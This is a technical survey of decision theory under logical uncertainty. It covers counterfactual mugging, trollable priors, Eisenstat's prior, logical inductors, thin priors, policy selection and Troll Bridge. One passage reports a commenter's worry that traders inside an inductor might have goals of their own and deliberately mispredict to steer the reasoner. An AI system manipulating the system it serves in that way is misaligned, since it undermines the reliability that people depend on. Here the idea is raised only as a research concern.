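According to the notes, this algorithm gives the right answers to both the mugging and the straight bet, given a suitable prior. The working below fills in the details. Let T_even and T_odd be PA plus the corresponding claim about the 10,000th digit, each with weight 1/2. Assume that the two theories' proofs about payoffs are equally long, and that Omega's edit to the agent changes the result of any digit calculation in B but not the search for B. Each entry shows the utility that a theory's short proofs assign to a program.

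| Program | Straight bet, T_even | Straight bet, T_odd | Mugging, T_even | Mugging, T_odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | −$100 | $10,000 | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Compute the digit and say yes if it is odd | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Say no | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With equal weights, these entries give the programs the same values as before, so the agent computes the digit in the straight bet and pays in the mugging.

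If Omega lies to an unedited copy instead, the mugging has the same payoffs as the straight bet, so UDT 1.5 computes the digit there too. UDT 1.5 therefore gets the mugging right only if the description of the world includes how Omega makes its prediction.

An agent could commit to UDT 1.5 in the sense that it can estimate every probability it needs by sampling finitely many proofs. But the definition is flawed because its formula for P(U = u | B) pools the proofs from all the theories, so a theory with longer proofs counts for less. If the proof that paying yields $10,000 is seven symbols longer than the proof that it yields −$100, and each extra symbol halves the chance of sampling a proof, then "odd" gets an effective probability of 1/129. Paying is worthwhile only if that probability is above 1/101, so the agent refuses, even though it gave the two theories equal weight.

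The agent also needs a list of theories in advance, and the notes don't specify which theories to include or how to weight them. A list that covers only the 10,000th digit doesn't help if Omega picks the 10,001st. To cover every combination of parities for 1,000 digits, the agent would need 2^1000 theories or a compact rule that generates them. If the coin is as easy to settle as 2 + 2, a theory that assumes the wrong outcome has short proofs that go through the contradiction, and the probabilities become meaningless.

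### How to mislead an honest mathematician

UDT 1.5 uses fixed weights and doesn't explain how an agent should revise its opinions as it proves things. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski wanted a computable prior for which learning mathematics would be conditioning on proofs, because he wanted reflective consistency. Outside problems like the mugging, the response to a proof that looks best before the agent finds it should still look best afterward, and conditioning has this property.

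He then found that a troll can manipulate such a prior. The troll in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) chooses which theorems to prove to a mathematician and never shows a false one. The simplest version of the result, which is mainly due to Garrabrant, makes these assumptions about the mathematician's probabilities P:

- a program can compute them;
- they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not";
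- they give no theorem of PA a probability of 0;
- the mathematician conditions on each theorem that the troll proves.

Take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll can lower it as follows.

1. Some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate the two kinds of sentence by computing P, which is impossible.
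2. The troll proves "x implies t" to the mathematician. This is a theorem because t is.
3. By conditioning on it, the mathematician rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x. All the cases where x is false remain.
4. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. The new probabilities still satisfy the assumptions, so the troll can start again.

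The troll raises the probability of x by doing the same to "not x". Demski compares this with learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into finitely many pieces that are reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. A troll can find endless surprising consequences of almost any claim and of its negation.

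Suppose the mathematician gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2 and then meets the troll. After six well-chosen theorems the probability can be at most 1/65, and after seven at most 1/129. An agent that commits to a policy at that point will refuse to pay Omega, although it has learned nothing a sensible person would consider relevant to the digit. The troll could have used other theorems to push the probability close to 1.

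An agent that fixed its prior before it met the troll would still pay in the mugging. But it would also use that prior for straight bets, and after seven of the troll's theorems it would decline a $100 bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd. Committing early therefore protects the agent in muggings but does not improve its other decisions.

Conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t changes which sentences a troll can manipulate but doesn't solve the problem. Demski shows that a troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of proofs so that the probabilities of some sentences swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a reason to think that even a weaker troll, who can't find theorems that halve the odds, would succeed.

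Demski worried mainly that mathematicians might troll themselves, since the order in which they happen to look for proofs could mislead them as much as an order chosen by an adversary. He found the result "concerning but not yet totally damning" for his programme, because the obvious way out is to revise probabilities by some method other than conditioning, and a mathematician who did so would prefer, by their own earlier judgment, to become one who conditions, and so would choose to be easier to troll. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he went further and doubted some of the assumptions behind his argument that an agent ought to condition on proofs.

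A participant in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the mathematician goes wrong by ignoring where the theorems come from. If someone shows you red balls from a pit of coloured balls, what you can infer about the rest depends on whether they picked at random or picked only red ones. Demski hadn't yet found a good way to model this.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat. It starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability. A random process draws sentences from μ one after another and rejects any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. This is Demski's 2012 process with a weaker consistency test. Eisenstat's new idea is to treat the sequence as the order in which the mathematician will learn the sentences. When somebody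 proves a sentence S, the mathematician conditions on "S is the next sentence in the sequence" rather than only on S.

If earlier sentences have not settled S, S could always be drawn next, so its probability is at least μ(S) and, by the same reasoning, at most 1 − μ(not S). No sequence of theorems a troll chooses can push the probability outside this range. The proof of trollability doesn't apply because it assumes that the mathematician conditions on the theorem alone.

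A program can compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy because the weaker test always finishes. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that Demski's earlier prior would need a halting oracle to check consistency, so a program can only approach its probabilities. If the mathematician eventually sees every theorem of PA, Eisenstat's probabilities converge to a coherent prior that assigns probability 1 to those theorems, and the limit doesn't depend on the order of the proofs.

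This prior comes closer than the others to something an agent could commit to. The weaker test can't detect that the axioms of PA refute "the digit is odd", since the refutation uses laws about all numbers, and the test treats each such law as a single unanalysed sentence. The digit therefore stays uncertain until the announced sentences settle it. A logically updateless agent could fix the prior at the start, pay Omega after computing "even", and still use that result in a straight bet.

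The weak test also leaves the prior without information the agent needs. The prior doesn't connect a general rule about how Omega pays with the particular case in which the digit is odd and the agent would pay. Someone would have to add each such connection as a separate sentence. For the same reason, if the agent learns from a single general sentence that 90 percent of the claims in a long list are true, it learns nothing about any particular claim.

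A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn introduction to the result, objected that the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense. The chances μ(S) add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any given level. In the mugging, the lower bound μ(S) keeps the probability of "odd" above the paying threshold of 1/101 only if μ("odd") is itself above 1/101, which is possible for at most 100 sentences. For any other coin, the bound does not rule out a troll turning the agent from paying to refusing before it commits. If μ("odd") is 2^−20, about one in a million, the bound alone ensures that the agent pays only if the prize exceeds about $105 million.

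Another reader asked whether nature really has to draw sentences from μ. The answer was that the mathematician only pretends it does. The bounds hold against an adversary, but the mathematician keeps expecting the next sentence to come from μ, however one-sided the sentences so far have been. Someone who sees a long run of blue blocks come out of a box that also holds red ones, and knows about the red ones, would start to suspect that whoever is showing the blocks prefers blue. A mathematician with Eisenstat's prior never comes to suspect such a bias. Another commenter called the prior's way of avoiding trolling "a bit cheaty".

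Demski still considered logical induction the best account of uncertainty about mathematics. It resists trolls but isn't exactly a Bayesian prior. Demski hoped that other simple sampling processes would have more of its advantages.

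## Logical inductors and the problem of a prior that stays ignorant

Eisenstat's prior keeps a digit of pi uncertain, but only because it leaves out most of the connections between sentences. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences much as a market sets prices, eventually learns any pattern that an efficient program could profit from by betting. But it also keeps learning the results of calculations, and an agent that relies on it has no simple way to set those results aside.

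*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a market in which a share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner must buy or sell shares in φ at the price P_n(φ), so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 1/2. The reasoner receives a growing list of theorems, which by day n might include everything that PA proves in at most n characters. The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders each day, using time at most polynomial in n.

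On any given day, many ways of assigning "true" or "false" to sentences are consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives a trader's shares and cash a definite value. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

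Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader never risks more than the $4.50 it has spent by day 9. From day 10 every share is certain to be worth $1, so the profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

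Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. According to a commenter on Yuan's post, the algorithm simulates the efficient traders and combines them into one weighted super-trader, which can exploit any market that one of them can. It then finds and uses prices at which the super-trader places no orders.

Such prices exist only if traders adjust their orders continuously as prices change. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other will place an order at every price. If the trader instead moves gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

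### What holds in the limit and what holds on a given day

The market's guarantees hold because no trader can exploit it. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. A similar argument shows that the final prices are coherent. The limit of a logical inductor over PA therefore shares the defect of every coherent prior that is certain of PA. It assigns probability 0 to the 10,000th digit of pi being odd.

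The more interesting results concern sentences that nobody has proved yet. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA has no general proof of this. The inductor learns to expect one of these outputs on the nth input by day n, which may be long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

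The price settles at the frequency of true sentences when no efficient trader can find a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. If those digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent until it has the resources to determine the digit.

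| Property | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Prices are coherent | In the limit |
| Theorems that a fast program can list have prices near $1 | After some day that nobody can usefully bound |
| Each possible value of an unpredictable digit has a price near 10 cents | After some day that nobody can usefully bound |
| Prices are sensible on the day an agent commits to a policy | No guarantee |
| Beliefs about what follows from a falsehood are sensible | No guarantee |

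An inductor also remains an inductor if someone changes its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days. The definition therefore allows absurd prices for the first million days. One would hope for better in practice, but the algorithm is far too slow to run at a useful scale.

An agent that took its probability for "odd" from the current price would pay Omega while the traders could not yet calculate the digit, and refuse once they had calculated that it is even. Any other agent that updates on its own computations would do the same.

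The market also doesn't reliably price what would follow from an odd digit. The probability that Omega pays, given "odd", is the price of "odd and Omega pays" divided by the price of "odd". If the price of "odd" has fallen to $0.0001, the price of "odd and Omega pays" can be anything from $0 to $0.0001, so the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1. Both shares will turn out to be worthless, so no trader earns money by pushing the ratio towards a sensible value. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the market's beliefs about a falsehood to be reasonable while the refutation is still far off, but they have no proof of this.

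### Actions the agent never takes

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar problem with the agent's own actions. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff according to the inductor's prices conditional on that action. It may take the $5 forever.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It spends this money on conditional bets, which count only if their condition comes true. These bets make taking the $5 look better than taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about that action were accurate, and its bets about taking the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The chicken rule addressed the same problem in proof-based agents.

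Garrabrant considers a counterpart of that rule, in which the agent takes each action with a small probability regardless of what it expects. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to prefer the $10. But an agent that makes many decisions may eventually take a disastrous action while exploring. Exploring an action also differs from choosing it, because others may be able to predict one but not the other.

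Suppose the agent explores the other action 1 percent of the time. Besides the $5 or $10, it receives $100 times the probability that a predictor assigned to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore.

| Agent's usual action | Bonus | Payoff from taking $5 | Payoff from taking $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
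| Take $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The agent always finds that taking the $10 is better by $5, so it learns to do that and earns about $11 a day instead of about $104. It treats the predictor's forecast as fixed because nothing it does while exploring changes the forecast.

One commenter thought that provability could solve the simple choice between $5 and $10 if the inductor obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day and gave proven sentences a probability of 1. The commenter added that Garrabrant was interested in problems where the agent can't prove what follows from its actions and has to generalise from experience.

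### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. Each day has its own random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows when it acts. The predictor is a much stronger logical inductor but learns each bit only much later, so on the day it gives each value a probability of 1/2. It can accurately predict what the agent would do if given a false value of the bit.

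When the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects it would take the $5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of $100, the agent's possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Payoff when the bit is 0 | Payoff when the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
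| Take $10 on 0 and $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, but the agent learns to take the $10 every time.

1. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to win. Exploration shows that the $10 pays $5 more, so the agent takes it.
2. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done on 0, which its present action doesn't affect. The $10 again pays $5 more, so the agent takes it.
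3. The predictor learns that the agent takes the $10 on 0, and the reward never arrives.

An agent that didn't know the bit would do better. It would have to act the same way for both values, so the predictor's forecast for 0 would be a forecast of its action. Taking the $5 would average $55 and taking the $10 would average $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5 and would average $45 a day more than an agent that knows the bit.

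This problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the $5 the agent gives up when the bit is 0 in place of the $100 Omega asks for. But both values of the bit occur in the actual world, so the agent earns $47.50 a day less than it would with the best policy. Even someone who refuses to care about impossible worlds can't dismiss this loss. An agent that tried whole policies for long stretches could discover the loss from experience, but Garrabrant's agent compares only the actions available once it knows the bit.

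Garrabrant thinks such cases are common. A person without a secret may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players hide the strength of their hands in much the same way. The example also shows a failure of reflective stability, because an agent that doesn't yet know the bit but foresees that it will take the $10 either way would want to bind itself to act differently.

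### Why there is no earlier state to condition from

An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to the probability of 1/2 that it gave the bit before learning it. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it computes each new day's prices by running more traders for longer, and no list of evidence explains how the prices changed.

In *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant tried to bring inductors closer to the Bayesian form. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, where each bit stands for a basic sentence. It isn't given any theorems, so to reason in PA, one matches sentences to bits and conditions on the theorems proved so far. One can use the same inductor for ZFC by conditioning on different theorems. Every stage is already a proper probability distribution, so conditional probabilities always make sense. Garrabrant hoped this would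 help build a logically updateless version of UDT, since the agent could choose its policy without conditioning on the theorems. He later concluded that it didn't work for that purpose.

Benson-Tilsen gives an example of the difficulty. Condition a universal inductor on an early stretch of the string, perhaps a thousand bits, which is enough to define pi and very large numbers. Then ask whether the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1. At an early stage, the answer is at best about 1/2. At a stage late enough for traders to have calculated the digit, it is close to 0 or 1. The agent has conditioned on the same thousand bits both times:

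P_early(digit is 1 | first 1,000 bits) ≈ 1/2

P_late(digit is 1 | first 1,000 bits) ≈ 0 or 1

The digit entered the late distribution through the traders' bets, so removing evidence doesn't remove it. The agent also can't query the late inductor for the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out the other way. The agent could save an early stage of the inductor and use it to choose policies, but the outcome would then depend on which stage it saved.

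A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought this opacity mattered even apart from decision theory. Some traders might be programs with their own goals, and might predict badly when that would influence the reasoner in ways that serve those goals. The inductor's guarantees apply in the limit, so they don't prevent this on a particular day, even after the inductor has run for more than long enough to absorb every fact the reasoner knows.

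### Thin priors

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin prior, a name he credits to Jessica Taylor. It would be a set of beliefs about mathematics that an agent can compute and choose policies by without conflict between its earlier and later selves. He lists four requirements:

- Thinking longer about the prior, without conditioning on anything, adds no mathematical facts to it. The prior has taken in a fact once it starts penalising worlds in which the fact is false.
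- The prior gives good estimates of what follows from each policy.
- The agent can benefit from any amount of later computation.
- The prior is thin and not merely small.

A small prior is a finite belief state that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. An agent with a small prior is trivially reflectively stable, because it carries on with whatever looked best at one moment. But this stability does little to help people predict the agent's behaviour, since the agent may have used the small prior to hand its decisions to almost any program. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a thin prior would serve as the agent's beliefs throughout, so that people could analyse the agent's behaviour. He would accept a small prior if people understood it well and it contained enough for the agent to learn from later computations.

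He leaves open what kind of mathematical object a thin prior is. It might be a probability distribution over the results of all computations, from which the agent can calculate the probability of any short list of results in a reasonable time. It might be the rule described earlier, which takes assumed results and returns a best guess about everything else. Or it might be a set of beliefs about each action the agent could take, so that the prior includes the consequences of actions from the start.

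The requirements to add no facts and to estimate consequences well can conflict. Suppose the agent thinks for some number of steps and then fixes its prior. Omega's program is complicated, and until the agent has traced what it does on an odd digit, the agent assigns only a 1 in 1,000 chance to there being any prize. A policy of paying is then worth ½ × (1/1,000 × $10,000) − ½ × $100 = −$45. If the agent traces the program and finds the prize, the value rises to $4,950. If it calculates that the digit is even, the value is −$100.

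| Steps of thinking before fixing the prior | Tracing takes 1,000 steps, the digit 1,000,000 | Tracing takes 1,000,000 steps, the digit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | −$45 | −$45 |
| Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| More than 1,000,000 | −$100 | −$100 |

When the digit is the easier calculation, no amount of thinking gives the agent a prior that includes the prize but leaves the digit uncertain. Tracing only Omega's program doesn't by itself solve this, because the program calculates the digit before it decides what to do. The agent would have to skip that step and follow the odd branch anyway, much as Nesov's Omega replaces the parity test.

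Learning from computations removes part of the conflict. Under the most ignorant prior, the policy of tracing the odd branch and paying if it contains a prize is worth 1/1,000 × $4,950 = $4.95, and refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the prize before it fixes the prior. But the prior must already connect the trace to what Omega would do if the digit were odd, and that connection must remain after the agent has calculated that the digit is even. A thin prior would consist largely of connections like this one.

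Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the question is well posed. In ordinary probability, a standard way to assign beliefs from limited information is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one the information allows. For a completely unknown digit, it gives each value probability 1/10. He wants an equivalent for computations, and asks how an agent can think about its thinking without doing any of it. The standard method doesn't carry over directly, because the worlds that satisfy the axioms of PA already agree on every digit. To apply it, one must first decide which consequences of the axioms the agent should overlook.

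A commenter thought there should be a solution if the aim were a prior that isn't actively bad, rather than the correct one. Someone would still have to judge which priors are bad.

### Beliefs that answer questions on demand

*UDT1.01* (Appel 2024), a series of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, starts from the practical difficulty that if a later self is to defer to an earlier one, the earlier self needs opinions about situations it never considered. The later self must therefore be able to query the earlier self's beliefs, which can't just be a finished list.

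A standard logical inductor doesn't work this way. A trader's bet on one sentence may depend on the price of any other, so the algorithm has to find all the day's prices together. By day n it has sensible prices for only about polynomially many sentences, but there are exponentially many questions of the form "what happens if I take this action in that situation?" The algorithm also has to check that no trader overspends, which would mean working out each trader's bets on every question anyone might ask.

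Appel wants the earlier self to think about each question for a short time, proportional to the question's length. The parity of the trillionth digit of pi gets about 12 units of time, and the parity of the quadrillionth digit gets about 15. Neither is nearly enough to compute the digit, so the agent pays Omega. If the question is about the third digit, or whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent works out the answer almost immediately and keeps its money. The same rule should help it cooperate with a much weaker agent that cooperates only if it can follow the stronger agent's reasoning, as in ASP.

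The rule makes the decision depend on notation. If Omega wrote "the billionth digit" as a string of a billion 1s, the agent would have time to calculate the digit while reading the question, and would refuse to pay. Appel accepts this and thinks it unfair to demand more updatelessness, because an agent can't decide well without enough time to understand the problem. But an agent that expected such a question would still want to bind itself to pay before hearing it, so the rule is not fully reflectively stable.

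To build an inductor that answers questions, Appel imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where every sentence of length n has a room on floor n. Traders start on the ground floor each day and work their way up. Their bets on floor n can depend only on prices on that floor and below, from that day or earlier. On each floor they can leave some money for the next day and carry the rest up.

This arrangement makes each price computable by itself. To price a sentence of length 50 on day 3, the algorithm solves at most 150 finite problems, balancing the market for up to 50 floors on each of 3 days. The arrangement also keeps traders within their budgets, because on any floor they can spend only what they carried up or left there earlier.

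Appel describes three remaining problems. First, some arguments from sure loss stop working, because traders can't use the prices of long sentences to correct the price of a short one. Appel had relied on such an argument to show that an agent would want to adopt the algorithm.

Another problem concerns how much an earlier self thinks a later decision matters to it. A trader can move a price a long way with a fraction of a cent if nobody bets against it, so market prices may indicate that a great many later decisions are important. An agent that defers to these prices can lock itself into terrible choices. Appel suggests replacing prices with auctions, in which a trader has to stake real money on every claim of importance, but hasn't worked out how.

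The last problem is with very long sentences. A trader that always leaves some money behind has almost none on the highest floors, where a more patient trader can set absurd prices. A trader that carries its money too far up may never get it back. Even if it does, it has to wait so long between bets that it trades on very few days. Appel is nearly certain that by day n an inductor can price sentences well up to a length of any fixed multiple of n, and thinks this extends to any polynomial in n. Beyond that, an inductor can improve the prices of longer sentences only by doing so on fewer days.

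Appel concludes that an agent should expect its early beliefs about very distant questions to be worthless. A later self facing such a question should consult a more recent version of itself, provided the early version also estimates that the decision has little effect on it.

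## Logical time and how much to compute before committing

In Appel's scheme, a later self defers to an earlier one, but "earlier" has little to do with clock time. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, illustrates logical time with chess. A player considers moving a bishop, plays out the rest of the game in their head, loses that imagined game, and moves another piece instead. The real move depends on how the imagined game went, so it comes later in logical time. In general, a computation is logically later than the computations it depends on or can predict. Demski means this as an aid to intuition and doesn't want it formalised except as part of a theory of how one logical fact influences another.

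Logical time and clock time can differ when one program predicts another. Suppose program A runs on Monday and program B on Tuesday, in a game where each program's best move depends on the other's. If A simulates B and B ignores A, A moves first in clock time but second in logical time. Newcomb's predictor is in A's position, because it fills the box before the player chooses, but what it puts there depends on the player's choice.

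If B also simulates A, neither program ever finishes, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. At least one of them has to use a shortcut, such as extrapolating from how similar programs behave in smaller problems, and any shortcut can go wrong. Demski concludes that the program that computes for longer always adds some information of its own, even if a weaker program reliably predicts its choice, so the two never form a perfect loop.

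A simple model of logical time lists theorems in order of proof length, and a fact becomes available when the search reaches its proof. The model gets complicated if programs use different axioms, because stronger axioms can give short proofs of facts that otherwise need long ones. Each program can then be later than the other in one respect, as when an agent using PA faced a predictor using ZFC. Logical inductors learn to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so the amount of computation each has done roughly determines their order.

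### Choosing a policy early and using it late

An agent could run a logical inductor briefly, choose a policy, and then run the inductor for much longer before applying the policy. Demski's *Predictable Exploration* sketches this method, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives the full version.

Let P_n be the inductor's prices after n steps, and let f(n) be a number much smaller than n, such as log n. A policy is a program that takes P_n and returns an action. The agent proceeds as follows.

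1. It runs the inductor for m = f(n) steps.
2. It finds the policy p with the highest value of E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy at x is p], where E_m is the expected value according to the prices P_m.
3. It runs the inductor for the remaining steps, up to n.
4. It takes the action p(P_n).

The formula uses x instead of n because, after only m steps, the inductor may not have sensible prices for sentences about a number as long as n. The agent therefore chooses one policy for all problems with the same f(x). If f(n) is log₂ n, rounded down, an agent that stops after 10 steps chooses one policy for all x from 1,024 to 2,047. The policy can still respond to the true n, because it runs later.

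The agent occasionally tries a random policy from its list to learn what each one leads to. The list grows with n so that it eventually includes the best policy. If the list grew too quickly, the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be one that the prices overvalued. Demski thinks slower growth would let traders correct this by betting against the top candidates.

Suppose a counterfactual mugging depends on whether a digit is even. Computing the digit takes a million steps, and the agent has 100 million in total. After 1,000 steps, the prices already reflect Omega's offer correctly.

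| Steps before the agent chooses a policy | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying | What the agent does when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pays |
| 10 million | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |

In both cases the agent knows by the end that the digit is even. The agent that chose after 1,000 steps pays anyway, because that is the policy it chose. It also gets the straight bet right, since the best policy there is to accept only if the final prices show that the digit is odd.

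A single function f can produce both rows of the table. If f(n) is √n, an agent with a million steps chooses after 1,000, and an agent with 100 trillion steps chooses after 10 million. An agent whose computing power keeps growing will therefore pay on this digit for a while and then stop. A slower-growing f postpones the change, but with f(n) = log₂ n, even an agent with a trillion steps chooses its policy after about 40 steps, when the inductor's prices may still be absurd. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

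Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski answered that an inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use, and preferred to ask how the agent wants to respond to each fact.

Dai had proposed something similar, UDT2, on a private mailing list in 2011, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. When Paul Christiano asked what the difference was, Demski said that he could define policy selection precisely, and that it is only mostly updateless, with f controlling how updateless it is. He did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

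### Predictors that run for less time

Policy selection also does well in agent simulates predictor, where an agent loses money by working out what a weaker predictor has done. Suppose the predictor runs an inductor for a million steps, and the agent again has 100 million steps. If the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, the predictor has time to repeat that choice and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know what is in the box, and its best policy is to one-box whatever it later finds, so it gets $1,000,000. If it chooses after 10 million steps, it knows the contents, so it two-boxes and gets $1,000.

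The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent can one-box just over 95 percent of the time and expect about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always one-box, because two-boxing one time in a hundred costs $10,000 on average and gains only $10.

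A proof-based agent probably can't use the same method. According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, it would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to check that the predictor's proofs contain no errors. An argument in the comment, based on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, concludes that such a stopping point is very unlikely to exist. An inductor can learn to trust the predictor without checking, so a suitable point quite likely exists for an inductor.

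Deciding early also helps with exploration. In Garrabrant's example with a bonus of up to $100 for being expected to take the $5, the agent learned to take the $10 because the predictor couldn't predict when it would explore. If the agent decides whether to explore after f(n) steps, a predictor that runs for longer can work out the decision. Exploring the $5 then pays $105 and exploring the $10 pays $10, so the agent learns to take the $5.

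Demski also considers an agent that exists only because of a prediction. Its creator examined its code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses a policy before working out that it exists, it will choose to plant them. But an agent could easily start with some information about itself or its surroundings, and then even a very early choice may be too late.

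### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem by Sam Eisenstat that policy selection fails. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. For an agent that sometimes explores at random, crossing to explore counts as a dumb reason.

In the version Demski applies to policy selection, the stream is worth 5, a safe crossing is worth 10, and a crossing that ends in an explosion is worth 0. An agent that decided to cross and wasn't exploring would get 10. But for large enough n, it can reason as follows.

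1. Suppose I have proved that crossing yields 0.
2. The stream yields 5, so my best policy is to stay off the bridge.
3. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when I explore, so crossing yields 0.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0.

The agent can then prove outright, by Löb's theorem, that crossing yields 0. It takes the stream, crossing only when it explores, so every crossing ends in an explosion.

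A smaller f doesn't solve this, because however slowly f(n) grows, it eventually becomes large enough for the agent to find the proof before it chooses a policy. An agent that uses an inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. Making the explosion less harmful doesn't help either. An agent that is certain of everything it can prove would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it would be certain that the explosion would happen.

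Demski gave only a sketch of the proof for policy selection, and said he hadn't checked it in detail. Christiano doubted it, and suggested the case of a trader that starts with 90 percent of the market's money and has a strong preference for the agent crossing. Demski replied that if the inductor's price for a sentence jumps to 100 percent as soon as it proves that sentence, this trader loses its money at once. He accepted that the argument might fail for inductors that adjust more gradually.

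One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can do that. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging it insane, and that a player who starts by assuming "I would be mad to play this" could reject any move. If he is right, the problem is how the agent evaluates actions it doesn't take, and changing when it commits wouldn't fix it.

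### How early is early enough

The outcomes of the mugging and of agent simulates predictor depend on f, but Demski has no principle for choosing it, and he calls policy selection "a dirty trick". An agent that chooses its policy too early might refuse to pay Omega because its prices happen to favour some being that rewards refusal, while one that chooses too late has already computed the digit. *Predictable Exploration* sketches an approach in which the agent decides at the earliest stage where it can do so sensibly, but says it isn't clear what "sensibly" should mean.

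The agent also can't reconsider its policy. Demski expects that one could prove some kind of consistency, because an agent that would prefer a different, equally fast policy can use its current one to look up what the inductor predicts the other would do, and do that. But a policy chosen early may not be clever enough to do this. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that the method may not show how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use while remaining reflectively stable.

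Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer. The agent would run the inductor for f(f(n)) steps and use those prices to decide how to use the prices after f(n) steps, which would in turn determine how to use the final ones. With f(n) = √n and 10^16 steps in total, the agent makes its first choice after 10,000 steps instead of 100 million. That is early enough for the digit that takes a million steps to compute, but a digit that takes 1,000 steps needs yet another layer, which would put the first choice after 100 steps.

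Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, answered that extra layers protect the agent from more facts but leave the first choice to a less sensible process. He thinks no general rule can avoid both prices that are too early, which reflect too little information, and prices that are too late, which reflect too much. In his view, to know which information to use, the agent must either have thought about all of it already or have been lucky with its prior.

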